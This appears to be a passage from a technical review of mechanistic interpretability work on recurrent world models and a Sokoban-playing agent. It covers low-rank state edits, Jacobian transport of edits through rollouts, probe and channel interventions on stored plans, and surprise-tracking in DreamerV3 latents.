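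On taxi routes through Manhattan, the method reduced the effective number of dimensions in the hidden states from 160 to 53. When two routes reached the same place with the same destination, the model continued them identically 71% of the time, up from 65%, so the summary was still far from complete. The transformer also still reads its whole history when it runs, so an edit to the latest hidden state might have no effect. The small network computes each step from only that state and the next token, so in its rollouts an edit would have to pass from one step to the next.

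## Following a single edit through an imagined rollout

A recurrent world model can carry a one-time edit forward only in its own state, so an experimenter can follow where the edit goes. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (August 2026), Yang Liu and Yuming Chen redirected 12-step imagined rollouts in a model of two colliding objects by editing the starting state along only four directions. A month later, in *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) followed the change through the rollout.

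### Two discs and a state of 192 numbers

The simulated world is a square arena in which two discs of radius 0.25 move in straight lines and bounce off each other and the walls. Each disc's position and velocity have two components each, so eight numbers describe the scene. The network receives these numbers, with a little noise, instead of images. It observes timesteps 0 to 4, then gets no more observations until the timestep where the experiment starts, usually 7, when it gets one. Then it runs for 12 steps on its own.

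Its recurrent state has 192 numbers, made up of a 48-number memory and a 16-number block for each of the two discs, plus a shared 64-number memory. At every step the network first updates the memories from the previous state. It then computes the two blocks from the memories and, if there is one, the observation. This resembles the division between $h_t$ and $z_t$ in Dreamer, but without random draws. A new observation changes only the blocks at first and reaches the memories one step later.

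Liu and Chen trained their main networks on pairs of trajectories with the same past. In one trajectory of each pair, one velocity component of one disc jumps at a timestep between 5 and 9, and the simulator continues from the changed scene. These counterfactual trajectories made up half of the training data, so the networks were trained to continue after the same kind of change that the experiments make. An agent that learns only from its own experience would not normally get this training.

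The network accepts actions as input, but both studies set every action to zero and used no policy or reward, so the experiments can show how an edit changes predictions but not how it changes decisions.

### From pairs of states to a one-shot edit

Liu and Chen started from the network's own response to a changed observation. They ran the network twice with the same history and noise, once with the true observation at step 7 and once with one velocity component raised or lowered by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264. The difference between the two resulting states is the network's response to the new velocity. Each step lasts 0.25 time units, so the largest edit shifts a disc by 0.79, about one and a half times its diameter, over the rollout if it hits nothing.

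They stacked 1,024 of these differences as the rows of a matrix $D$ and factorised it by singular value decomposition, $D = L\Sigma V^\top$. The first $r$ columns of $V$, which form the matrix $U_r$, are the $r$ directions that reproduce the differences with the smallest total squared error. An edit of rank $r$ may change the state $s$ only along these directions:

$$s^* = s + U_r\,c$$

A linear regression computes the coefficients $c$ from an input $x$ of 12 numbers: the requested change in each of the four velocity components, and the eight current positions and velocities.

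$$c = W^\top x + b$$

After fitting $W$ and $b$, Liu and Chen could specify a velocity change without showing the network the changed observation, whereas an interchange intervention always needs a source run to copy from. They applied the edit once and let the network run for 12 steps without further correction.

No edit can produce a future that the network is unable to predict, so Liu and Chen first checked the network's rollouts when it did see the changed observation. In the three networks they kept for the final test, at least 92% of rollouts met the study's requirements in every condition.

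### Why four directions were enough

Liu and Chen tried ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32 on three networks. They compared each edited rollout with the simulator's continuation of the changed scene, so their scores include model error as well as any fault in the edit. A rollout passed if it stayed within five limits, which covered the edited velocity, the values that the edit should leave alone, derived quantities such as the distance between the discs, the positions and velocities over the next 12 steps, and consistency with the simulator's physics.

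They scored rollouts with and without collisions separately. The collision group contains rollouts in which the unedited run includes a collision and the edit changes what happens later, though not necessarily the collision itself. A rank succeeded only if at least 80% of the rollouts in each group passed in at least two of the three networks.

Ranks 1 and 2 failed, and rank 4 passed. Rank 4 was still the smallest that passed when Liu and Chen replaced the regression's coefficients with ones computed from the actual difference between the two states. Ranks 1 and 2 therefore had too few directions to pass, even with a better regression.

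The experiment edits only four velocity components, two per disc, which makes a rank of 4 less surprising for a state of 192 numbers. If the network responded linearly to its observations, the differences would span at most four directions, and fewer than four could not control the components independently. The order of updating also confines the differences to the two 16-number blocks, so they can span at most 32 dimensions. Liu and Chen did not test rank 3, and they describe 4 as the smallest tested rank that worked, not as the dimension of the network's state.

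They then fixed the procedure and applied it to three newly trained networks, with a new basis and regression for each. These are the shares of rollouts that passed:

| New network | Without collisions | With collisions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Second | 100% | 92.2% |
| Third | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third network missed the 80% requirement in rollouts without collisions, where the limit on future errors is about twice as strict. Two successes out of three were enough under the rule Liu and Chen had set in advance.

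These percentages need a baseline because the error limits are loose for small edits. In rollouts without collisions, the study allows an error of about 0.14 to 0.16 in the edited velocity, depending on the component. The two smaller edits change the velocity by only 0.066 and 0.132, so an otherwise accurate rollout could be unaffected by them and still stay within this limit. Its future errors would be at most about 0.2, also within the limit of 0.29. Only the edits of 0.264 clearly have to affect the rollout for it to pass. If the three sizes were equally common, a network unaffected by any edit could pass about two thirds of the rollouts. Such a network would fail the 80% rule, but the third network's 71% is not far above two thirds.

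The controls are better evidence that the edits had a specific effect. Random changes of the same size failed in all three new networks. Edits for the wrong disc or timestep were also distinguishable from the intended ones.

### Reusing and combining edits

To test whether one alignment map could work at several timesteps, Liu and Chen applied the basis and regression fitted at step 7 unchanged at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9. At each of these steps, two of the three new networks passed, the same number as when the researchers fitted a new basis for that step.

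This is good evidence for a shared map, but only over a narrow range. The training data contained velocity jumps at all five steps, and at each step the network had just received an observation. The test does not show whether the same edit would work in the middle of a rollout, after the network has run for several steps without observations.

Liu and Chen also changed both velocity components of one disc at once, using a basis and regression fitted only to single changes. In networks trained with single changes, the median pass rate was 90.1%, compared with 97.0% when the network was given the changed observation. For networks whose training data also included double changes, the corresponding rates were 98.0% and 99.0%.

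The regression treats a double change as the sum of two single ones, but the networks did not respond that way. Liu and Chen measured the mismatch on a scale where 0 means exact addition and two equally long changes at right angles would score 1.41. The median was 0.62 in networks trained with single changes and 0.50 in those trained with both kinds. The edits mostly worked anyway, which suggests that rather different changes to the state can lead to nearly the same future.

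Liu and Chen trained a third group of networks only on ordinary trajectories. When these networks were given an observation with a double change, 88.1% of their rollouts still passed, so a network can learn to continue from a changed velocity without training on counterfactuals. But their responses were less additive, with a mismatch of 0.86. Liu and Chen did not try the four-direction edit on them, so we don't yet know whether it works in a network with ordinary training.

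### The failed test with positions

Liu and Chen also shifted one position coordinate by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. In all three networks they tested, the edited rollouts stayed within the error limits, but so did rollouts with a random change of the same size and rollouts with no edit. No network passed the test of whether the edit worked better than one aimed at the wrong disc.

The size of the shifts may explain this. On the study's error scale, a rollout unaffected by a shift of 0.20 has an error of at most 0.36 in the edited value, and the limit in the velocity experiments is 0.39. If the same limit applied to positions, a rollout could pass even if the edit had no effect on it. As Liu and Chen point out, the failure doesn't mean the network lacks position information or that no position edit could work. But without the unedited rollouts for comparison, these edits would have looked successful.

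### Carrying the edit forward with Jacobians

Liu and Chen found that the network does not carry a velocity edit through 12 steps by copying the same four coordinates from each state to the next. They fitted a linear approximation to a single step of the network, and only 1.6% to 2.8% of its response to changes along the four directions remained along them. If the response had spread evenly over the 192-dimensional state, the share would have been 4/192, or 2.1%.

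Chen and Liu used Jacobians to find where the rest goes. The Jacobian of an update is the matrix of its partial derivatives. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which number $i$ in the next state changes with number $j$ in the present one. If $J_k$ is the Jacobian at the unedited rollout's state after $k$ steps, a small initial change $\delta_0$ becomes approximately

$$\hat\delta_k = J_{k-1}\cdots J_1 J_0\,\delta_0$$

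In the moving-object example, where a velocity edit becomes $(k,1)$ after $k$ steps, all the Jacobians are the same matrix. In a trained network they depend on the state, so each rollout has its own product of Jacobians. *Analysis of Error Propagation in Autoencoder-Based Reduced-Order Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026) uses the same kind of product to find the largest factor by which a small change can grow over several steps.

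Chen and Liu applied the product to the four edit directions as well, which gives a transported subspace of at most four dimensions at each step. Calculating it requires only the unedited rollout. They then ran the edited rollout and measured how much of the actual difference between the two states, by squared length, lay in each subspace. The ranges cover three networks:

| Steps after the edit | In the original subspace | In the transported subspace |
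|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–13.7% | 86.9–97.4% |
| 12 | 1.4–10.6% | 87.8–98.3% |

After one step, almost none of the edit's effect remains in the original four directions, but most of it still lies within some set of four directions after 12 steps. In a separate test on nine networks, with rollouts not used to fit the edits, the transported subspace contained 90.7% to 98.7% of the difference over the first ten steps.

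The network's design explains much of the sudden departure. The edit starts in the 16-number blocks. Without an observation, the network computes the next blocks from its memories, so the edit's whole effect has to pass through those memories, which the original subspace leaves out. The low figure after one step therefore does not show that the network keeps changing how it stores velocity.

The figures also don't show how much the subspace moves after that first step. Chen and Liu compare the later differences with the original subspace and with a new one for each step and rollout, but not with, say, the transported subspace from step 1. One set of directions might work for all the steps without observations. A researcher could test this by fitting a shared basis to the differences at early steps of some rollouts and evaluating it on later steps of others.

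### Restarting from the predicted edit

A subspace could contain 95% of a difference and still miss the part that matters for the future. Chen and Liu therefore tested the predicted change directly. At each of the first ten steps, they added $\hat\delta_k$ to the unedited state and let the network run from there to the end. If $e_{\text{unedited}}$, $e_{\text{edited}}$ and $e_{\text{restart}}$ are the errors of the three rollouts over the remaining steps, the recovery is

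$$\text{recovery} = \frac{e_{\text{unedited}} - e_{\text{restart}}}{e_{\text{unedited}} - e_{\text{edited}}}$$

The score is 0 if the restart is no better than the unedited rollout and 1 if it is as good as the original edit. The target is the network's own rollout after receiving the changed observation, not the simulator's, so the network's errors about physics don't count against the restart.

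Chen and Liu planned the test for ten networks, but one failed the preliminary check on its predictions. For the other nine, median recovery ranged from 0.744 to 1.034 across 18 combinations of network and collision group, and was above 0.85 in 17 of them.

The full test also required a restart to do better than three alternatives of the same length: the change with its sign reversed, a change for the wrong disc, and a change in another direction within the four-dimensional subspace. Sixteen of the 18 combinations passed the full test, and seven of the ten networks passed in both groups. With so few networks, the 95% interval for the share that pass in both groups runs from 40% to 89%.

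One of the two failures was the combination with the highest recovery, 1.034. Recovery counts only the cases in which the original edit improved on the unedited rollout, and this network had too few of them to meet the study's requirement. A high recovery therefore means that the Jacobians predict a helpful edit well, not that the edit usually helps.

The summary also takes the median over restart steps within each rollout. If the prediction worked before a collision but not after it, the median could hide the later failures. Reporting recovery separately for each step, aligned to the collision, would be more informative.

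### An LSTM without the block structure

Chen and Liu repeated the transport test in three LSTMs with nearly as many parameters as the main network. They treated the hidden and cell states together as the recurrent state, which has 384 numbers. In an LSTM, an observation can change all 384 at once, so the edit does not begin in a small, separate block.

This network needed more directions. In development tests, ranks 1, 2 and 4 failed in every network, and 6 was the smallest rank that worked in all of them. The transported six-dimensional subspace held 93.6% to 99.7% of the later difference, and restarts had a recovery of 0.894 to 0.986. So the transported subspace's good fit is not just a product of the main network's design.

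The LSTM test was easier in one respect. Chen and Liu made the edit from the actual difference between the two states, keeping the part that lay along the six directions, instead of using a regression to compute it from a requested velocity. They also left out the comparisons with wrong-disc and reversed edits. The result shows that an LSTM carries a small change forward in a similar way, but not that an experimenter could specify the change from a requested velocity alone.

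Each of the main results in both studies comes from between three and ten small networks, all trained by the same two researchers on one simulated world. The closest independent evidence concerns visual world models. *RolloutFaith* (2026) reports an editing method that, in all nine combinations of model and task, improved predictions over the eight steps after editing stopped, although in five of them the benefit shrank at longer horizons. *RolloutFaith* also reset individual parts of the edited state to their unedited values and measured how much of the improvement disappeared. The parts that carried the correction differed between architectures.

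### Which directions affect the future

The four edit directions show how a changed observation enters the state, but not which changes to the state matter most for later predictions. Control theory treats these as separate questions. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) explains that controllability describes how easily inputs can change a state, and observability describes how strongly the state affects the outputs.

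To study the effect on outputs, Chen and Liu built what they call a future-response operator. It is a matrix $R$ that converts a small change in the present state into changes in the predicted positions and velocities over the next eight steps:

$$R = \begin{bmatrix} C_1\,J_0 \\ C_2\,J_1J_0 \\ \vdots \\ C_8\,J_7\cdots J_0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The Jacobians carry the change forward to step $k$, and $C_k$ converts it into changes in the eight numbers predicted at that step. $R$ has 192 columns and 64 rows, one row for each of the eight numbers at each of the eight steps. For the object moving along a line, the row for its position after $k$ steps would be $(1,k)$ and the row for its velocity would be $(0,1)$.

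Chen and Liu tested $R$ by pushing the state along 52 directions, each time by a tenth of the original edit's length, and running the network. The predicted and actual effects ranked the directions in almost the same order, with median rank correlations of at least 0.9994. But the order was easier to get right because the set included four directions chosen because $R$ predicted a large effect and four for which it predicted none. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes are correct.

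Even if a change along some direction strongly affects the output, the network may not normally use that direction. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) warns that real data may rarely produce changes along the most sensitive directions.

The edit changes which directions are most influential. Chen and Liu computed these directions for the unedited state, the edited state and the state after a changed observation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edit increased their overlap with the directions for the changed-observation state by 0.08 to 0.10 in two networks, but by less than 0.01 in the third. Influential directions computed before a first edit may therefore no longer apply when making a second.

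### Where one linear description fails

The 52 test changes were small. At full size, the edit can take the state far enough for its Jacobians to change. Chen and Liu measured the resulting error by using $R$ from the unedited state to predict the whole effect of the edit:

$$E = \frac{\|\Delta Y - R\,\Delta s\|}{\|\Delta Y\|}$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the full edit and $\Delta Y$ is the actual change in the next eight predictions. A perfect prediction gives an error of 0, and predicting no effect gives an error of 1.

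| Network | Median error without collisions | Median error with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.42 | 1.16 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.19 | 0.62 |

Even without collisions, the linear prediction misses between a fifth and two fifths of the edit's effect. In every network, the error is more than twice as large in the collision group, which Chen and Liu describe as rollouts where the edit changes later contact. For the first network, predicting no effect in this group would be more accurate than using the linear prediction.

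The approximation may well fail at collisions, because it describes small departures from the unedited rollout, with the same collisions happening at nearly the same times. If the edit makes one disc miss the other, the later velocities change abruptly, and rates of change measured along the unedited rollout can't predict them.

Chen and Liu also checked whether $R$ changes steadily between the unedited and the edited state. If it did, its value halfway would be the average of its values at the two ends. They measured how far the halfway value was from that average, as a fraction of the total change in $R$. The median gap was 0.08 to 0.24 without collisions and 0.28 to 0.52 with them, so averaging the values at the two ends would not repair the prediction either.

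The restarts can succeed despite these errors because a restart uses the linear approximation only up to the step where it begins. The full network computes the rest, including any later collisions. In an explanation of the whole rollout, a linear high-level model may therefore work between collisions but needs a separate rule for the collisions.

### A small entry point and a small state

Chen and Liu distinguish a small entry point for edits from a small state that can run by itself. The first study established an entry point, because changing the state along four directions is enough to start a new future, but the network then uses all 192 numbers to compute that future. A small state that runs by itself would need closure, meaning that its present values would have to determine its next ones.

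Neither study tested for such a state, and Chen and Liu write that their experiments do not settle whether one exists. The transported subspace does not qualify, because computing it requires the full network's Jacobians at every step of the unedited rollout.

Four velocity components could not have closure in this world anyway, because whether the discs collide also depends on their positions. The full set of eight positions and velocities has closure, since the simulator needs nothing else. The obvious experiment is to use the network's decoder, which reads those eight numbers from the state, as the alignment map $\tau$, and one step of the simulator as the high-level update $G$.

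Liu and Chen's check on physical consistency already includes this comparison. It decodes a state, advances the result by one simulator step, and compares it with the next state the network predicts. But the check allows errors of 10 to 20 times the typical scale of the values, so it screens out only badly wrong rollouts, and passing it is almost no evidence of closure.

A real test would report these one-step errors, including those after edits. If they were large, the network might still follow simple rules that differ slightly from the simulator's, so the researcher would also have to fit $G$ to the network's own rollouts. The most direct test would use pairs of states that decode to the same eight numbers but differ elsewhere. If their rollouts diverge, the rollout depends on something not included in the eight numbers.

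## Interventions on the stored plan of a Sokoban agent

The two-disc networks predicted a world in which nobody acted. A Sokoban agent does act, so researchers can check whether editing its stored plan also changes what it does. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes across a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

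Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used reinforcement learning to train DRC(3,3), a recurrent network with three convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer keeps a hidden state and a cell state, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The board is 10 by 10 including its outer wall, so the whole recurrent state has 19,200 numbers. Before each move, the network runs all three layers three times on the same view of the board, updating the state each time.

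DRC(3,3) stores moves that it will make dozens of steps later, and its weights contain part of a transition model, a rule for how the board changes after a move. This makes it relevant here even though it was not trained to predict the next board and produces no imagined rollouts. In a rollout, the state after $k$ steps represents the world at step $k$, whereas a single state of DRC(3,3) contains a plan for many future moves, which the next update revises. Experimenters therefore have to distinguish the update at which they make an edit from the future move that the edit concerns.

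### A plan laid out over the board

Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes on the 192 numbers that the network stores for each square. One probe predicts the direction, if any, in which a box will next move from that square, and a second does the same for the agent. The box probe scored 86.4 out of 100 and the agent probe 72.3 on F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real cases the probe finds. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

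In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found similar plans in a DRC(3,3) they trained themselves. They also tried to read the plan by time, using probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes took a layer's whole cell state as input and had 64 times as many parameters as the probes for single squares, but they did only slightly better than probes given just the board.

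Linear probes recover a plan organised by place rather than by time. An alignment based on "the next push from this square" therefore captures the plan, while one based on "the move at step 7" would mostly miss it. However, if two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the next-push variable describes only the first crossing, and the network has to store the second somewhere else.

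### Editing the next move

To test whether the agent uses what the probes read, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the state $h$ at the square of the box or the agent. If $p$ is the probe's direction for, say, "up", then $p\cdot h$ is the probe's reading. The edit is the smallest change that raises this reading to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\;\alpha - p\cdot h)$$

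They also set the readings for the other directions to zero. An edit succeeded if it changed the agent's action as intended. In positions from hard levels, box edits succeeded 49.3% of the time and agent edits 7.1%.

Many box edits seemed to fail because the new push would have trapped a box. The team therefore added a best-case score, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without an obvious trap. On this score, box edits reached 82.5% and agent edits 20.7%. But at the original success rates of 49.3% for box edits and 7.1% for agent edits, three independent tries would succeed at least once in 87% and 20% of cases. The extra tries alone could explain the rise, so the rise is weak evidence that traps caused the failures.

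The agent's stored route matters only between pushes, because the box plan determines where the agent goes while it is pushing a box. The test did not separate these two situations, so the low score for agent edits doesn't mean that the stored route is useless.

### What happens when the editing stops

If the imposed plan is worse than the agent's own, the agent usually forms a better one as soon as the edits stop. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the box plan on each of the first four steps, and the agent followed it. On the fifth step, when they made no edit, the agent switched to a shorter route.

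They suggest that this happens because they edited only the current square. The rest of the state still encoded the old plan, and the network had to reconcile that plan with the edit. The network also receives the real board as input at every update, so it can work out a good plan from scratch.

A later experiment supports the first explanation. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built a level with two routes from a box to a target, one of length 13 and one of length 7. They wrote both routes into the starting state, each two squares short of the target, and let the network run. It completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. So, on this single level at least, a one-shot edit can last even when it favours a worse plan, provided that it covers most of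 a route.

If a single edit doesn't change the agent's behavior, the result is hard to interpret, because the agent may use the variable but restore its original value before the edit can affect an action. Reading the variable after every update helps to detect this. If the agent's action follows the edited value for as long as that value lasts, the agent uses the variable but doesn't simply store it.

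Another solution is to choose levels where the agent has no reason to correct the edit. In a level with two equally good routes, the unedited agent took three steps to the right, turned back and went left. Editing its planned route only at the first step was enough to make it commit to either side.

The interpretation of self-correction also depends on the high-level model. If the model is that the agent carries out its stored plan, an imposed plan should last, so self-correction is evidence against the model. A model in which the agent uses the board to revise its stored plan at every update can predict the correction and be supported by it. But this second model must specify which plans the agent will abandon, because otherwise it could explain any result.

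Bush and colleagues changed the walls in the middle of a level and used probes to track the agent's plan. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the agent found another in all five of the examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in only three of five. The agent may replace a blocked plan more readily than it improves a working one.

### Edits repeated at every step

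In their main experiment, Bush and colleagues avoided the problem of self-correction by repeating their edits. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the solution and tried to make the agent take the long one. At every step, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the direction for the first move of the long route until the agent had made that move. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the whole level by the long route.

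After edits to the third layer, the agent took a longer path in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box along a longer route in 80.6%. Edits using random directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. The box result was much less clear in the first layer, where the edits succeeded in 56.2% of cases and random directions in 31.5%. The random baseline for the agent's path also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across five sets of random directions. Some random edits may have worked simply by disrupting the short route.

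The 98.8% does not necessarily contradict the 7.1% for agent edits in the other study, because the tests differ in almost every respect. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route, repeated the edits, and used levels where the agent had to walk to the boxes before pushing them. Their result shows that the agent follows a plan kept in place by repeated edits, but not that the network would maintain the plan by itself.

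Even behaviour that outlasts the edits can be misleading, because it can persist when the state keeps no trace of them. In another set of levels, the agent normally pushes a box into the entrance of a corridor, blocking it. Bush and colleagues edited the state at every update until that box had moved, then stopped, and the agent could go on to solve levels it would otherwise have failed. By then the box was out of the way, so the changed board alone could explain the later success.

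### Channels that store pushes

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) replaced probes with a simpler method, inspecting the channels of the hidden state by hand. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, and each channel has one number per square, like a map of the board. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many directly encode future moves. In a "box-right" channel, high activity at a square means that a box will go right from there.

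They counted 59 path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. The other 37 mostly show the next action or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

If the path channels contain a plan that the network carries from move to move, erasing their memory should lower the solve rate. The team set the previous values of chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current board and the remaining channels. On medium-difficulty levels, erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of this gap comes from the number of channels, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The network therefore relies on the information stored in these channels. The ablation can't show that this information consists of pushes. Showing that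 requires edits with a predicted result.

For those edits, the team changed channels according to their labels in 10,000 positions and checked whether they could make the agent take any alternative action. The probe scores in the last two rows are the best-case ones from the earlier study:

| What the researchers edited | Agent redirected |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the board | 99.7% |
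| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-move and agent-move channels | 88.1% |
| Box-move channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-move channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the least informative about planning, because those channels feed the output almost directly. The channels do much better than the probe for agent moves but barely better for box moves, where the error ranges overlap. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan without controlling it.

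### Growing a path and cutting it back

Because the plan is visible in single channels, the weights between channels show how the network builds it. Each layer updates a square by applying a kernel, a small table of weights, to the 3-by-3 patch around it, and uses the same kernel for every square.

When a box-right channel is active in column 3, the forward kernel passes that activity to column 4, because a push to the right would take the box there and another push to the right might follow. A backward kernel spreads activity from column 6 to column 5 when a box must leave column 6 to the right, because the box could have arrived from column 5. These kernels are the learned part of a transition model, since they encode where each push takes a box.

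Other weights start the paths at boxes and targets, and the kernels extend them until they meet. Other kernels let a path turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These are weaker, so a path tends to go straight until a wall, box or target stops it by adding negative activity at its own square.

The same kernels can also prune a path. When a path runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back from that point and weakens the path, which lets an alternative grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on 512 levels, using cases where a planned push lost more than half its activity in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. They made the negative value positive, which prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term channels. They think the short-term figure is lower because negative activity in those channels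 has other uses.

However, this edit replaces the negative signal with a positive value, which the kernels would spread to the neighbouring square in any case. Setting the value to zero would be a cleaner test of pruning.

When two paths compete for the same box, short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, and only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good paths, removing the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both paths active. Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier found no sign that the network evaluates several plans and picks the best, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. The later result shows that the network can represent two candidate paths at once. It usually favours the path that connects first, which is often but not always the shorter one.

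The network's activity fades as a path gets longer, whereas a program that extends a path until it meets its target would work on a board of any size. With a small replacement for its output layer, the network can run on larger boards, but it solves a simple zigzag level only up to 15 by 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25. An explanation that fits short plans can therefore fail for long ones, even though every step follows the same rule.

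### From long-term to short-term channels

The path channels also solve the problem of two pushes from one square. Short-term channels predict moves well up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels do so from about 10 steps to the end of the level. Suppose one box will cross a square to the right, and another will later cross it downwards. Before the first push, the network keeps "right" in a short-term channel and "down" in a long-term one. Once the first push is over, "down" appears in a short-term channel too:

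| Channel, at the shared square | Before the push right | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term right | Active | Inactive |
| Long-term down | Active | Fading |
| Short-term down | Suppressed | Active |

An LSTM's gates make this possible. At each update, the cell value $c$ and the channel's activity $h$ follow

$$c_n = f\,c_{n-1} + i\,j, \qquad h_n = o\,\tanh(c_n)$$

Here $i$ is new content, $j$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it enters, $f$ controls how much of the old value remains, and $o$ scales the output. Taufeeque and colleagues traced what feeds the gates of one short-term "down" channel. The long-term "down" channel contributes to $o$ the whole time. But while the short-term "right" channel is active, it pushes $j$ towards 0, so almost no new content enters the short-term "down" channel and it stays inactive.

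After the push, the network's input shows the agent and the box in their new positions. Weights that detect them add activity of the opposite sign, which deletes the move just made. The short-term "right" channel becomes inactive, $j$ rises, and the pending "down" push passes through.

For upward pushes, the long-term activity does not fade afterwards, so the network copies the push rather than moving it. Erasing only one copy might therefore have no visible effect.

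The alignment here changes over time, but a separate map for each timestep would not capture it, because the traced mechanism does not count timesteps. Completing the first push releases the second, and this can happen at different steps in different runs. A second push due in six steps would presumably still stay in the long-term channel if the first were due in three. The alignment map therefore has to depend on the state. It must read the later push from the long-term channel while another push occupies the square, and from the short-term channel afterwards.

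Because of the transfer, editing the long-term channel shouldn't change the next action, so a test that scores only the next action would make the channel look unused. Writing "down" into the short-term channel too early should also fail, because the closed gate would suppress it at the next update. An informative experiment would edit the long-term channel before the first push and follow the edit until the second push is due. The agent has time to correct itself before then, so the second box should have two equally good routes.

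Taufeeque and colleagues report no such experiment. Their evidence, average channel activity and average contributions to the gates, is consistent with a transfer, but the network might also compute the second push afresh from the new board. Blocking the long-term channel's contribution while leaving the board and the other channels unchanged would distinguish these explanations.

The team found long-term and short-term channels in four more networks trained from different random starts. Each network had 2 to 5 long-term and 26 to 31 short-term channels. An automatic method labelled these channels by how well they predict moves. The replication therefore shows that the division is common, but it does not show that the transfer works the same way in each network.

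### How much of the planning program interventions have tested

Together, these results suggest a high-level program in which the agent starts paths at boxes and targets, extends them, cuts back dead ends, selects the strongest path, and acts on its next push, though the evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Part of the program | Tested by intervention |
|---|---|
| The agent acts on the stored push | Thousands of positions, scored on the next action |
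| The network carries the plan between moves | Erasing path channels, scored on solved levels |
| Dead ends weaken the path behind them | 512 levels, scored on the neighbouring square |
| The stronger path suppresses the other | One constructed level |
| Paths grow from boxes and targets | One level with partial paths written in, and rescaled weights on larger boards |
| A later push passes to a short-term channel | Not tested |

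The first row is the strongest case for a causal abstraction because the agent usually responds to the edits as predicted. Most of the evidence about how paths grow comes from the shape of the kernels. Weights are good evidence of what the network can compute, since they apply to every input. But the tidy kernels in the account are averages over many kernels, and most of the individual kernels the team plotted for downward pushes do not match the ideal pattern.

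Nobody has yet written out the whole program, run it beside the network and compared the two after the same interventions. None of the three studies uses interchange interventions, so the program has no overall IIA, and testing its parts separately can't replace that measurement.

The program is also incomplete. It concentrates on the hidden state, although replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every move reduced performance by 21.3%. It doesn't explain when the agent switches between boxes. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, in ways that don't match the best plan. The program lacks closure for those choices, because the next plan depends on something its variables don't include.

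## Editing the latent states of Dreamer-type and Atari world models

Unlike the Sokoban agent, a Dreamer agent uses the same state to imagine rollouts and choose actions, so editing that state could change either the rollouts or the actions without changing the other. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) edited small DreamerV3 world models to test whether their recurrent state tracks how inaccurate their recent predictions have been.

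The deterministic part of the state, $h_t$, has 256 numbers in these models, compared with 4,096 in the largest DreamerV3. Aadithiyan trained them on three simulated control tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart (cartpole), reaching a target with a jointed arm (reacher) and swinging up a pendulum. The models received three to six measurements per step instead of images. Aadithiyan collected the data for the analysis using random actions rather than a trained policy.

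### A running count of surprises

The KL divergence between two distributions for $z_t$, one from the encoder and one from the dynamics predictor, measures how surprising an observation was. Aadithiyan trained a linear probe on $h_t$ to predict whether this divergence would exceed its median. Since the network computes $h_t$ before it receives the observation, the probe has to forecast the surprise from earlier steps.

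Aadithiyan then compared the probe's score with a discounted count of recent surprising steps:

$$C_t = \sum_{i\ge 0} \gamma^i\,\mathbb 1[\text{KL}_{t-i} > \text{median}]$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 for a surprising step and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma=0.95$, which halves a step's weight about every 13 steps, the count explained 80% of the variation in the score on cartpole ($R^2=0.80$), compared with 52% for the current divergence alone.

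This high-level variable is a summary over time, but its update is simple. The next count is 0.95 times the present one, plus 1 if the next step is surprising. An alignment map can therefore read it from a single state. An imagined rollout has no observations and so no new surprises, so the count would shrink by 5% per step in a model that kept it.

The good fit doesn't prove that the network counts anything. Surprises may come in runs because some physical situations are hard to predict, such as a fast-spinning pole. A network that stored only the pole's speed could then produce a score that follows $C_t$. On cartpole, reconstruction error correlates more with the pole's angular velocity (0.50) than with the count (0.40). Aadithiyan made this comparison for reconstruction error but not for the probe's score. One way to distinguish between the two explanations would be to give the model false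 observations for several steps, then compare its state with that of an undisturbed run in the same physical situation.

### Equal surprise, different errors

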